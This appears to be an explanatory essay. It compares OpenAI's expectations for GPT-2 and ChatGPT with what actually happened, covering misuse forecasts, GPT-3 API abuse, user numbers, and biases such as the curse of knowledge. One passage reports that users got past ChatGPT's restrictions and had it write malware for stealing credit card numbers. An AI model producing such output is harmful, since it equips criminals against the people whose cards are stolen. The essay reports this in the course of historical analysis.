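OpenAI could see how people used GPT-3 much better than it could with GPT-2, because every GPT-3 request passed through its own servers. By March 2022, after almost two years of running the API, it had caught the hundreds of would-be abusers mentioned in the first section. OpenAI had expected some of their aims to be rarer and had not expected others.

OpenAI's 2019 list of feared harms included spam and abusive content, so it partly covered even the surprises, such as medical spam and racist role-play. But these general categories were not much help in deciding what to look for, because someone who sells dubious remedies has different motives and methods from a foreign propagandist and calls for different countermeasures.

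OpenAI capped the length of GPT-2's output because people in past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. The inference was reasonable, but the caps were ineffective. OpenAI later worried more about short posts, which would make misleading material written by someone else look popular.

The contrast with 2019 suggests that a developer sees far more misuse when it can watch the users, but GPT-3 was also a much more capable model, so more people may have wanted to misuse it. The figure of "hundreds" would count even a spammer whom OpenAI stopped at the first attempt, before they harmed anyone. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people had access, how many attempts went unnoticed, or how much damage the successful ones did.

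The 2022 review also described effects other than misuse. Customers were using GPT-3 to write advertising copy and summaries much faster, and OpenAI said this sometimes eliminated jobs and sometimes created them. It noted that fully automated copywriting could benefit the people who sell it while worsening the information available to everyone else. The 2019 post's list of malicious uses did not cover this kind of harm, in which the customer breaks no rule and deceives no one in particular.

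### Scoring the 2019 predictions

The February 2019 post listed four benefits and four malicious uses. The table scores both, separately for GPT-2 during the staged release and for the models that followed. The entries in the right-hand column rely partly on a retrospective in *Import AI 375* by Jack Clark (2024), who had by then co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company. Clark concluded that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later.

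| Prediction in February 2019 | GPT-2, up to November 2019 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Convincing in surveys, but OpenAI found no campaign | Happened, with less effect than feared by 2024 |
| Impersonating people online | No experiment and no reported case | Happened, according to Clark |
| Abusive or fake social media posts | Middlebury showed it was possible | Happened; racist role-play also appeared on the GPT-3 API |
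| Spam and phishing | Some discussion, but no cases found | Happened; medical spam appeared on the GPT-3 API |
| Writing assistants | Early tools, including one for programmers | Common by 2022, especially for advertising copy and summaries |
| More capable dialogue agents | Demonstrations and research prototypes | ChatGPT |
| Translation without special training | Rudimentary | Routine in chat models |
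| Better speech recognition | No clear example in OpenAI's six-month review | Improved, largely through models trained on recordings |

On a strict reading, GPT-2 itself fulfilled one of the eight predictions, writing assistants, and partly fulfilled another, dialogue agents. In May 2019 Hugging Face released a conversational demo built on GPT-2 models, and by July researchers were trying to adapt GPT-2 for dialogue systems that help users complete tasks. OpenAI listed these projects in its August review. They were early signs of what was coming, but nothing about them suggested a product with a mass audience.

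OpenAI's 2019 post listed dialogue agents among the "near-term applications" of language models, three years and nine months before the company released ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore foresaw the kind of product that would make it famous. But the post described it in only four words, in a bulleted list between writing assistants and translation, and didn't indicate that any one of these would matter much more than the others.

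Most of the predictions on OpenAI's list came true with later models, but they were easy to get right. People were already sending spam, impersonating each other and writing fake news, so somebody was almost certain to use a cheap text generator for these things eventually. OpenAI also set no threshold for judging any of the eight predictions wrong, so a single fake article in 2030 would have been enough to fulfill "generate misleading news articles".

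The list left out low-grade content that people produce to make money online, which Clark thought was probably the most disruptive use of language models up to 2024. OpenAI had been looking for malicious uses, but most of this material comes from people who want advertising revenue or search traffic and have no particular wish to mislead anyone. OpenAI's remark about automated copywriting shows that it had noticed the problem by 2022, once it had paying customers.

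### Right about the kind of harm, wrong about the date

Clark wrote that the harms that had seemed "imminent and significant" in 2019 turned out to be further away than he and his colleagues had thought and, at least so far, less significant. People were using AI for the malicious purposes on the list, he wrote, but the internet "still has integrity".

Clark attributed the error in timing to how OpenAI's staff had imagined misuse. They asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, and so pictured an attacker with OpenAI's skills and resources. Very few organisations have these. Most people who might want to misuse a text generator needed one they could use without programming, and Clark thought that much of the annoying or disruptive use grew as simple interfaces such as ChatGPT became available. He saw the same pattern in fake images.

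This fits the other evidence fairly well. The people OpenAI found discussing misuse in 2019 mostly lacked the skill to carry it out. GPT-2 came as a set of files, and using it for propaganda meant setting up software, perhaps training the model further, and sorting through the output. Difficulty of use can't be the whole explanation, because from May 2019 people could also use GPT-2 by typing into a simple web page. But those pages ran the smaller models, and GPT-2 was also bad at following instructions. A spammer who wanted 200 words about a particular pill would have struggled to get them.

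Clark also thought the 2019 post should have included more experiments. The credibility surveys supported the claim about news articles, although they came after the announcement, but there was no evidence for the claim about impersonation. Without a test for each misuse, outsiders could not tell which of OpenAI's worries were based on evidence, and OpenAI may have found it hard to tell too.

His judgment about severity is more likely to become outdated than his judgment about timing. By June 2024 it was already certain that the harms had not followed soon after February 2019, but how serious they would become was still unknown. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote, and in 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* listed phishing, scams and personalised propaganda among the misuses to expect from current systems. Someone who scored the same predictions again after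 a major AI-run fraud or election campaign could reasonably give OpenAI more credit for the warning, while still faulting it for getting the timing wrong.

Clark's harsher criticism was that withholding the model may have backfired. He suspected that OpenAI's departure from normal practice spurred others to build and publish similar models, partly to prove the company wrong, and that fewer copies would have appeared if it had simply released GPT-2.

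The evidence that OpenAI's secrecy led others to copy GPT-2 is mixed. The Brown students published their copy partly to make a point about OpenAI's policy, and the Grover team started work soon after the announcement. But the Grover team wanted to study detection, Google had its own reasons for lending out its chips, and companies such as Nvidia were training large language models anyway. OpenAI's secrecy probably produced some of the copies and brought others forward, but researchers would probably have wanted to build a bigger model even if GPT-2 had been fully public.

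The barrier would not have lasted in any case. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 cost at most about $100,000 in 2019 and would cost at most $500 by 2024. At that price, an attacker deterred by the original cost could afford to train a copy even if nobody had published one.

### Was the caution excessive?

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution relative to" its "apparent power". thezvi quotes a version of the sentence in which the caution is "disproportionate", but the claim is the same.

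The word "apparent" is somewhat misleading here, because GPT-2 appeared considerably powerful at the time. It looks weak beside the models of 2025, but in February 2019 it wrote better than any language model the public had seen, and even some people who opposed withholding it were impressed. If OpenAI means that the model's actual power to do harm turned out to be small, the record supports that claim. But the company learned this during the staged release and afterwards, so it could not have used the knowledge in February.

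OpenAI's explanation, discussed in the first section, was that it used to expect a sudden leap to human-level AI and thought the only way to prepare was to practise on weaker systems. Miles Brundage rejected this explanation. He also said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its care, according to Nolan.

The historical evidence partly supports both Brundage and OpenAI. In its February 2019 post, OpenAI explained the decision by citing misuse and the need for better publication habits, and never mentioned a sudden leap to human-level AI, which favours Brundage. But the senior staff member whom Shevlane interviewed described the release as practice for more dangerous models several years away, so OpenAI is right that rehearsal was one of the motives. Someone can want to rehearse for such models without believing that they will arrive all at once.

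Brundage describes GPT-2 as an early case of iterative deployment, which is accurate about the form of the release but more doubtful about what it achieved. Iterative deployment depends on seeing how people use each system, and OpenAI could see very little of how people used GPT-2 once they could download the weights. It learned more from the partners' experiments than from the public releases.

thezvi defends the staged release on the ground that it let OpenAI test whether GPT-2 was harmless "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". This isn't quite right. OpenAI could have cancelled the next stage, but it could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. Iterative deployment in the full sense became possible only with the API. The argument does work for the versions OpenAI was still holding back, and these included the one it feared most.

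The deeper disagreement in 2025 was about what developers should conclude from GPT-2's harmlessness. Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. If the next model is very different from the last, the last one's good record is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

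GPT-2's history supports them on this point. It was only one model, and its misuse would have been hard to detect during the period when none was visible. Within two years, its successor, GPT-3, attracted hundreds of would-be abusers, many of them doing things that OpenAI's safety staff had not anticipated. A developer that had concluded from the lack of visible misuse in 2019 that GPT-3 would not be misused would have been wrong, and would have had less reason to build the monitoring that found these abusers.

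## What did OpenAI expect of ChatGPT, and what happened?

Most OpenAI staff expected ChatGPT to draw tens of thousands of users at first, but it drew a million in five days. They expected a language model to excite the public before long, but thought it would be GPT-4, the stronger model already in development. So the company put ChatGPT online with limited server capacity, no paid version and a plan to look at the results after the holidays. Staff later recalled worrying about false answers and a bad reception, but not about what the program might do to schools or how Google might respond.

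### How OpenAI came to launch it

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 OpenAI project that could search the internet and write answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team liked WebGPT's conversational format and tried it with GPT-3.5, under the name "Chat with GPT-3.5". *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) also gives a research reason. OpenAI was training its models on human feedback, and conversations supply plenty of it because a user's next message often shows whether the last answer was good.

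The project was small. In *Inside OpenAI* (Gergely, 2023), engineering manager Evan Morikawa says that OpenAI's product group had about 30 engineers in the summer of 2022. A few of them worked on the chatbot in one room with some designers, researchers and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

The first testers did not take to ChatGPT. Brockman told Kahn that they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried building expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. Forbes reported in February 2023 that the company had shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022 and returned to it that November, after the specialised ones failed to catch on among its own staff. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told the magazine (quoted in Willison, 2025).

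The team also gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, emailed each of them daily to check in. Liam Fedus, a researcher, recalled that about 10 percent used it every day, which would be about five people. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took this as an early sign that people would keep using ChatGPT, but at the time it looked like weak interest. Daily use among invited friends is also a poor guide to how many strangers will try a product.

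OpenAI's staff also disagreed about whether to wait for GPT-4, which would make a better chatbot. Some wanted to release a more polished product because they had watched other companies' bots fail. Meta, for example, had just taken down Galactica, a model that produced false research.

The main argument against waiting was that a competitor might release a chatbot first. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI had heard Anthropic was developing one. The New York Times had reported a more general worry about competitors in February 2023, and Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, took that worry to be the main reason for the release. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim gave The Verge a different emphasis, saying that the co-founder John Schulman cast the deciding vote and that he and Sam Altman wanted to get AI into people's hands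 quickly.

Both accounts can be true, since a company can want public feedback and also want to get it before its competitors do. The hurry is a little hard to reconcile with the low forecasts, but OpenAI may have wanted researchers and investors to see it as first without expecting the general public to notice.

Schulman set ChatGPT's release date about two weeks in advance. Most of the system existed, but nobody had tested its security, so staff and outside groups tried to make the model misbehave. The unwanted outputs they found were all of a kind that GPT-3.5 also produced. "We didn't think of this model as a completely new risk," Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, says in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). Schulman said the team was content to release ChatGPT if it was more truthful and safer than the models already available, and the team's "limited evaluations"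 suggested that it was slightly better on both.

This standard compares the models' answers but doesn't account for how many people use them. Suppose, using invented figures, that ChatGPT gave false answers 20 percent less often than InstructGPT but had 100 times as many users, each asking the same number of questions. It would give 80 times as many false answers. The standard was reasonable for a trial with about as many users as the API. The safety decision therefore depended on the forecast of how many people would use ChatGPT, though nobody seems to have said so at the time.

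Doubts about ChatGPT's quality lasted until its launch. Mark Chen, who later became OpenAI's head of research, recalled on the company's podcast in 2025 that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked it ten hard questions the night before the launch and found about five of the answers acceptable. Sutskever told MIT Technology Review in October 2023 that he hadn't known whether ChatGPT was any good and had thought people would find it boring.

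OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November with a blog post and a short series of tweets from Altman. The company told staff not to describe the release as a product launch, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a digest of a later article in The Atlantic. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the release.

The post listed the model's faults at length, beginning with plausible but wrong answers. It also invited users to enter a contest for the best feedback, with prizes of up to $500 in API credits, which are useful mainly to people who write software. The choice of prize is only a small clue about who OpenAI expected to use ChatGPT, but unlike most of the evidence, it dates from the day of the release.

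### What the staff expected

The best evidence of what people expected is what they did or wrote before they knew the outcome. For ChatGPT, this is mainly the bets employees made and the server capacity OpenAI provided, although journalists reported both only long afterwards.

Three accounts of the bets give different figures. In The Atlantic's version, which Willison (2023) quotes, an employee described a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) reports guesses from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and adds that OpenAI provided server capacity for 100,000 users. The Verge describes a poll on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which most people guessed between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic.

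| Account | Guesses | How many times larger a million is |
|---|---|---|
| The Atlantic (2023) | 100,000 at most | At least 10 |
| The Verge (2024) | Mostly 10,000 to 50,000 | 20 to 100 |
| Hao's book (2025) | A few thousand to tens of thousands | More than 10, and up to several hundred |

The accounts may describe separate wagers, or one wager that people remember differently. Hao co-wrote The Atlantic's article, so her two versions are not independent. The accounts conflict mainly over whether anyone guessed a million, and anyone who did may have posted a remark without placing a bet. Either way, the guess had no visible effect on the preparations.

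Excluding that guess, the staff's estimates were too low by a factor of at least ten, and a typical estimate was probably too low by a factor of 20 or more. The actual errors for the first week were slightly larger, because ChatGPT reached a million users with two days of the week left.

Server capacity is in one way better evidence of expectations than a bet, because a company that provides too little will embarrass itself in public. Engineers usually allow for more traffic than they expect, so capacity for 100,000 people is consistent with guesses in the tens of thousands. But OpenAI may have based capacity partly on what it felt it could afford. According to documents that Kahn describes, it was projecting costs of $416 million for computing and data in 2022, against revenue of just under $30 million.

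The timing of the launch also suggests low expectations. Turley told The Verge that he would "certainly not" have wanted to ship just before a holiday if he had known how big ChatGPT would be. He had planned to release it, go home, and come back afterwards to see what people wanted from an AI assistant.

OpenAI staff recalled being surprised by the response, but differed on how low their expectations had been. On 12 January 2023, six weeks after the launch, Altman told investors that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". That would have meant 100,000 users in the first five days, the same as the highest bet reported in The Atlantic. In March, Schulman told Heaven that he had expected ChatGPT to be intuitive and gain a following, but nothing like mainstream popularity. Fedus thought the odds were against any general-purpose chatbot, but said that the private test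 had given the team some confidence. Brockman was more pessimistic, and admitted to Kahn that he hadn't known whether it would work.

In December 2024, The Verge reported that the team had expected either total indifference or active contempt. This is hard to reconcile with what Schulman and Fedus had said in March 2023. The earlier, milder accounts, in which several people expected ChatGPT to do fairly well, probably deserve more weight, because a launch that nobody believed in makes a better story.

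On ChatGPT's first anniversary, Brockman wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, according to Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one*. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. If Brockman remembered correctly, the company did foresee public excitement but was wrong about which model would set it off. The excitement came a few months sooner than OpenAI expected, unlike GPT-2's harms, which it had expected years too early. But Brockman didn't quantify the excitement, and people who had bet on 50,000 users for ChatGPT may have expected something fairly modest for GPT-4.

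### How many people came

Within hours of the launch, users in Japan overloaded the servers and the site crashed while OpenAI's researchers slept. Fedus recalled that the launch meeting had been uneventful and that the team only realised the next day how big the response was. For weeks, visitors kept getting an error page because ChatGPT was at capacity.

Brockman announced the million sign-ups on Twitter, and *The Batch*, an AI newsletter, repeated the figure about a week after the launch in *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*. The count is OpenAI's own, and some of those people must have tried ChatGPT once and left. It can still be fairly compared with the bets, because they were about how many people would use ChatGPT, not how many would keep using it.

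The most repeated figure, 100 million users in two months, was an estimate by Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, not a figure from OpenAI. Teo quotes analysts at the bank UBS who wrote that they could not "recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app". But two people with knowledge of OpenAI's figures told The New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day at about the same time. Willison found this more reliable because Similarweb works partly from data that some people's browser extensions collect.

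Visit counts don't show whether ChatGPT had 30 million or 100 million users. Five million visits a day is about 155 million a month, or about five visits each for 30 million people and one or two each for 100 million. Either rate is plausible for a novelty. An outside estimate can also count someone twice if they use a phone and a laptop. Which figure is right matters for the claim that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing product in history, but even 30 million users was far more than OpenAI had prepared for.

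OpenAI's later announcements are more reliable, and they give weekly users, a stricter measure than sign-ups. Gergely reports the November 2023 announcement, The Verge gives the figure for late 2024, BNN Bloomberg the one for February 2026, and ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) the one for September. The last row comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

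| Date | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2022 | 1 million sign-ups | OpenAI |
| About the end of January 2023 | More than 30 million users | Two people with knowledge of the figures |
| About the end of January 2023 | More than 100 million users | Similarweb's estimate |
| November 2023 | 100 million weekly users | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | 300 million weekly users | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | 900 million weekly users | OpenAI |
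| September 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly users | OpenAI |
| December 2026 | Over 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying | OpenAI |

In 2026, ChatGPT took about five months to grow from 900 million weekly users to just under a billion in late July, but then apparently added 200 million in two months. Students returning in September could explain some of that increase. Only OpenAI can see the underlying data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from new users and how much, if any, came from a change in counting.

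### Known faults, many more users

OpenAI had foreseen much of what went wrong in conversations with ChatGPT. Its launch post warned of false answers, biased behaviour and harmful replies. Jan Leike, who led the team working to make models do what users want, told Heaven that the company had known people would find ways around its restrictions. Users got ChatGPT to write malware for stealing credit card numbers, among other things. According to Agarwal, the chatbot's popularity made problems that staff already knew about "bubble up and become critical".

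Schulman said his one real surprise was how much people probed ChatGPT's politics and cared about what they found. He thought OpenAI could have made better choices when collecting the training data. Those choices would have been easier to make before the launch, but a political slant in a research demo had not seemed urgent.

OpenAI was less well prepared for the cost of running ChatGPT. Altman said that each exchange cost "single-digit cents" in computing. Assuming five exchanges per visit at three cents each, five million daily visits would cost $750,000 a day, or about $23 million a month. That monthly cost is most of the revenue OpenAI had projected for the whole of 2022, and ChatGPT's users paid nothing until February 2023, when OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription. OpenAI also needed more people, and by November 2023 its product engineering team had grown from about 30 to 130.

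### Schools, Google and the money

Kahn reports that students were using ChatGPT for homework within 24 hours of the launch, and many schools soon banned it because they feared cheating. None of the OpenAI staff who spoke to Kahn, Heaven or The Verge mentioned expecting this, although a free program that writes passable essays is obviously useful to students.

The launch post may help explain how OpenAI misjudged ChatGPT's impact. It asked users to report harmful outputs, including those that came up in ordinary use without any attempt to trick the model. OpenAI's staff had therefore considered that innocent use might do harm, but they were looking for the harm in the text. A competent essay on *Macbeth* is not a harmful output, but it becomes a problem when a pupil hands it in, and inspecting the essay would not reveal that.

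Google responded within three weeks. On 21 December The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams across the company to respond to ChatGPT. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had withdrawn from daily business years earlier, returned for strategy meetings, according to Neuron Makers. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes the company's top lawyer calling in four employees on a Friday shortly before Christmas, disrupting their weekend.

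Search brought Google $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, about 60 percent of its revenue, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could take some of that business. Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says ChatGPT probably pushed others to release products. Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, worried that these products were appearing before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people would misuse them.

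OpenAI's staff had foreseen part of this, since they launched when they did partly because they expected competitors to release chatbots. But they seem to have thought the race was already under way and that they could only win or lose it. No one in the accounts asks whether the launch itself would speed up competitors, though OpenAI's hurry did a good deal to start the race it feared.

The effect on investment is harder to isolate. In January 2023 Microsoft announced an expanded partnership with OpenAI that included up to $10 billion in new capital, and investors reportedly valued the company at $29 billion. But OpenAI was already raising money when it launched ChatGPT, although it said the timing was a coincidence. Microsoft had been investing in the company since 2019, so it might well have put in more anyway. ChatGPT more clearly increased demand from other investors. Venture capital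 firms rushed to buy shares that OpenAI's executives, employees and founders were selling, and funding for AI start-ups held up in 2023 while start-up funding in general fell.

OpenAI's financial forecasts were still too low. The documents that Kahn saw in January 2023 projected revenue of $200 million for that year and more than $1 billion for 2024. By late 2023 the company was on track to gross $1 billion, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI turned an accident into a $86 billion startup*, and The Verge put ChatGPT's revenue at $4 billion in December 2024. Companies often quote the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, which overstates the year's revenue when sales are growing, so the forecasts may have been off by less than the implied factors of five and four. Kahn's account suggests that OpenAI made the forecasts after seeing ChatGPT's early success, in which case its staff were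 still underestimating demand.

In *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), Hao said that ChatGPT's success also widened an existing split within OpenAI. She and Warzel had interviewed ten current and former employees. Staff who wanted to build products saw proof of a huge market and pressed for more launches. Those who feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity saw 100 million people using a system in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that the company should slow down. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Hao traced the conflict to ChatGPT's release, but she also said that nobody outside knew why the board had acted.

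## Why did knowing the model not reveal how the public would respond?

OpenAI's staff knew how well their models wrote, but the response to each release depended largely on who could use the model, what they needed text for, and whether their friends were using it. The best explanation for both errors is that staff judged a release mainly by how much the model's capability had improved. GPT-2 was a large improvement that few people could use, while ChatGPT was a small one in a form almost anyone could use. Staff's familiarity with the models, their poor understanding of what misusers need, and the unpredictability of public response each explain part of what happened. All these explanations assume that staff were honest about what they expected.

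### Too familiar to be surprised

Three months after ChatGPT's launch, four of the people who built it tried to explain their surprise to Heaven. Sandhini Agarwal said that staff work on the models so much that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world". Liam Fedus had judged ChatGPT's chances by how often the many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot had succeeded. John Schulman pointed out that ChatGPT did about as well as its predecessors on standard tests. Jan Leike said he would love to know what was driving its popularity, but "we don't understand". All four already knew the outcome, and people are good at finding reasons for things that have already happened, so Leike's answer may be the most reliable.

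Psychologists have tested something close to Agarwal's explanation. Duke Today (2014) describes an experiment in which volunteers wrote out the same funny joke either once or five times. Those who wrote it five times found it less funny, expected others to as well, and were less inclined to share it. The experiment was one of five in *Too much experience* (2014), which concludes that people often predict others' feelings from their own. Some experience of a thing usually improves these predictions, but too much can make them worse. Campbell, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Shocking Will Others Find Lady Gaga?* that someone who has heard a joke a hundred times and doesn't allow for this will make "terrible predictions" about people hearing it for the first time.

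When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the models underlying it had been on the API for almost a year. A fluent answer to an odd question no longer amazed OpenAI's staff, but most of the public had never seen one.

Habituation can't fully explain the staff's misjudgment, though, because the friends and relatives who tried the prototype had not spent years with language models, and only about a tenth of them used it daily. If the staff had lacked only a newcomer's view, that test should have corrected them, but nobody seems to have raised their forecast very far because of it.

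Habituation also fails to explain GPT-2. Staff had played with that model for months before announcing it, which should have dulled their reaction, but they grew more worried. A defender of the theory could answer that the model kept surprising staff because it kept improving, and that they expected others to react as they did, startled in 2019 and a little bored in 2022. But this doesn't explain the 2019 forecast, which was about what spammers and propagandists would do. If staff also expected a story about unicorns to startle ordinary readers, they were right.

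### The curse of knowledge

A related bias is the curse of knowledge, the tendency of informed people to misjudge how things look to those who lack their information. The best-known demonstration is by Elizabeth Newton, who completed a psychology doctorate at Stanford in 1990. She had people tap the rhythm of a song from a list of 25 well-known ones, such as "Happy Birthday to You", on a table for a listener to identify. Listeners recognised 3 of 120 tapped songs, or 2.5 percent, according to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*. The tappers had expected them to recognise about half. Tappers hear the melody in their heads while tapping and find it hard to imagine hearing only knocks.

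Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured the bias more precisely and tested whether money or experience would eliminate it. They first asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real but little-known companies, using reports that covered the years up to 1979. A second group of students saw the same reports with the true 1980 earnings added, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They should have ignored the true figures, since the first group had not seen them.

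The informed students could not ignore it. Camerer and his colleagues describe their guesses with a simple formula:

guess = *w* × (true earnings) + (1 − *w*) × (first group's prediction).

A *w* of 0 means the guesser has set the extra knowledge aside completely, and a *w* of 1 means the guesser assumes that everyone else knew it too. Suppose the first group predicted earnings of $2 a share and the company earned $3. An informed student who guesses that the first group said $2.40 has a *w* of 0.4.

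The guesses generally fell between the two extremes, even though students earned a dollar for each one within 10 percent of the right answer. Telling them the correct figure after every guess did not help. Knowing the true earnings caused the difficulty, because students who had never seen them could guess the first group's predictions without any consistent bias.

Trading reduced the bias more. In another version of the experiment, groups of nine informed students traded an asset that paid whatever the first group had predicted, and their bias was about half as large. The less biased traders seemed to know they were less biased and traded slightly more often, which moved prices towards the right answer. In a betting pool where everyone places one guess, as OpenAI's may have been, less biased people can't gain extra influence this way.

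These experiments make it plausible that clever, well-paid people would keep misjudging outsiders. It is harder to say which way they would err. Newton's tappers overestimated how much others would understand. OpenAI's staff may have made the same mistake with GPT-2, since they knew how to get good text out of it and could easily have assumed that a spammer would too. Jack Clark later admitted that they had pictured an attacker much like OpenAI, which supports this reading.

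With ChatGPT, the same mistake would have produced a forecast that was too high. Staff who knew what a chatbot was good for, and assumed that everyone else could see it, should have expected many users. Their forecast was too low, which the mistake can explain only if they instead assumed that the public also saw the technology as old. They quite likely did. As Heaven notes, OpenAI had never pitched the earlier versions to the public, so what felt like a minor update inside the company was most people's first encounter with a language model. But the theory can explain an error in either direction, depending on which piece of knowledge one picks, so it would not have been much use as a warning beforehand.

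### Improvement in the model, or in who could use it?

ChatGPT comes close to a controlled experiment on what drives uptake, because OpenAI changed little from InstructGPT apart from adding conversational training. Leike described ChatGPT as "not a fundamentally more capable model". It had improved little on the measures researchers normally watch, so they had little reason to expect an unusual response.

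By other measures, a lot had changed. Anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT for free, without programming. Schulman adds that it was better at inferring what people meant, and that users who got a poor answer could get a better one by continuing the conversation. He had known that the program would be intuitive, so the staff were aware of its ease of use, but they seem to have treated it as a bonus even though it was most of what was new.

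Nobody can say how much each change contributed, since OpenAI made them all at once. A free web page was not enough by itself, because people could already type into GPT-2 on one in 2019, and it stayed a curiosity. The model also had to be good enough to be worth the visit. These conditions can be thought of as multiplying each other, so a model that falls far short on one will attract few users even if it does well on the others.

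| How people reach it | Share who can try it | Share of those who find it useful | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, free page | 50% | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| Good model, API | 0.1% | 20% | 10,000 |
| Slightly better model, API | 0.1% | 25% | 12,500 |
| Slightly better model, free page | 50% | 25% | 6.25 million |

The first three rows of the table show two modest audiences and one modest improvement. To someone who had followed those events, a forecast of tens of thousands of people for the fourth would have looked sensible. The API records could not have corrected that forecast, because they covered only people who wrote software and had asked for access, and not the much larger number who would never have applied.

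The economic historian Rosenberg describes this pattern in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. He argues that a "fixation upon workability" leads people to ask whether an invention will work and to neglect how people will use it. The radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use radio for private messages where wires could not run. He did not think of broadcasting to an audience. Broadcasting prevailed under David Sarnoff, an immigrant with little education who understood far less of the physics but could imagine radio bringing music and news into every household.

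Howard Aiken, who built early computers at Harvard, was just as wrong about his own field. In 1956 he wrote that if a machine for solving differential equations also turned out to suit a department store's billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence" he had ever encountered. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to communications. Lasers later carried telephone calls across the Atlantic, but only after other engineers developed glass fibres good enough to carry the light. Rosenberg argues that an invention often has to wait for a second one that makes it useful. GPT-3.5 arguably had to wait for a text box and some training in conversation.

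Unlike ChatGPT, most of Rosenberg's technologies spread slowly, because people had to rebuild things around them. In 1910, decades after the first dynamos, only a quarter of American factories used electric power, and the share took another 20 years to reach three quarters. ChatGPT's visitors already owned the phone or laptop they needed, so OpenAI learned of its error very quickly.

Rosenberg also shows that some famous misjudgments were less foolish than they look. Thomas Watson of IBM saw little market for computers in the late 1940s, when a computer was over 100 feet long and had 18,000 vacuum tubes. He was roughly right about that machine but did not foresee how far computers would improve. OpenAI's staff made something like the reverse error in 2019, when they worried about GPT-2 partly because of better models that did not exist yet.

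Rosenberg's examples are weaker evidence than their number suggests because, as he says himself, he chose them from the most important inventions of the century. People who misjudged successful inventions mostly expected too little of them. When people expected too much, the invention usually failed and histories left it out. Rosenberg does mention one conspicuous exception, the supersonic airliner Concorde, which flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. So close attention to what a machine can do may lead to disappointment as easily as to surprise, depending on whether anything else keeps people from using it.

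### What were the misusers short of?

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, how, and with what resources. OpenAI's 2019 list mostly described what GPT-2 could write. It included little about what propagandists wanted, what they already had, or what was holding them back. If something other than a shortage of text was holding them back, GPT-2 would not help them much.

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that producing more political misinformation would not lead people to read more of it. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. Most are read by a small group of very active people who, unlike other users, look for them, often because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. More supply would increase consumption only if these readers were running out of material, and they are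 not. The paper was about the much stronger models of 2023, so its argument applies even more to GPT-2.

Better-written misinformation would also fail to reach most people, who get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. Simon and colleagues argue that reliable news is so much more common than misinformation that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. They doubt that tailoring messages to individuals changes this, because the expensive part is getting the right message to the right person, which depends on advertising systems that a text generator does not improve.

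Suppose that writing takes up a tenth of a propaganda campaign's budget, and the rest goes on fake accounts, advertising and staff. If writing becomes free, the same money buys about 11 percent more propaganda. Had writing taken up four fifths of the budget, the money would buy five times as much. OpenAI could therefore have been right about GPT-2's prose and still have misjudged the danger by a large factor, because it didn't ask what share of a campaign's budget goes on writing.

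Later experience gives some support to the view that propagandists were not waiting for cheap text. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) notes that by 2024 a person could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Mediocre text had become almost free, yet Clark judged that year that the harms on the 2019 list had been milder than feared. If propagandists had been waiting for cheap text, one would expect them to have done more with it.

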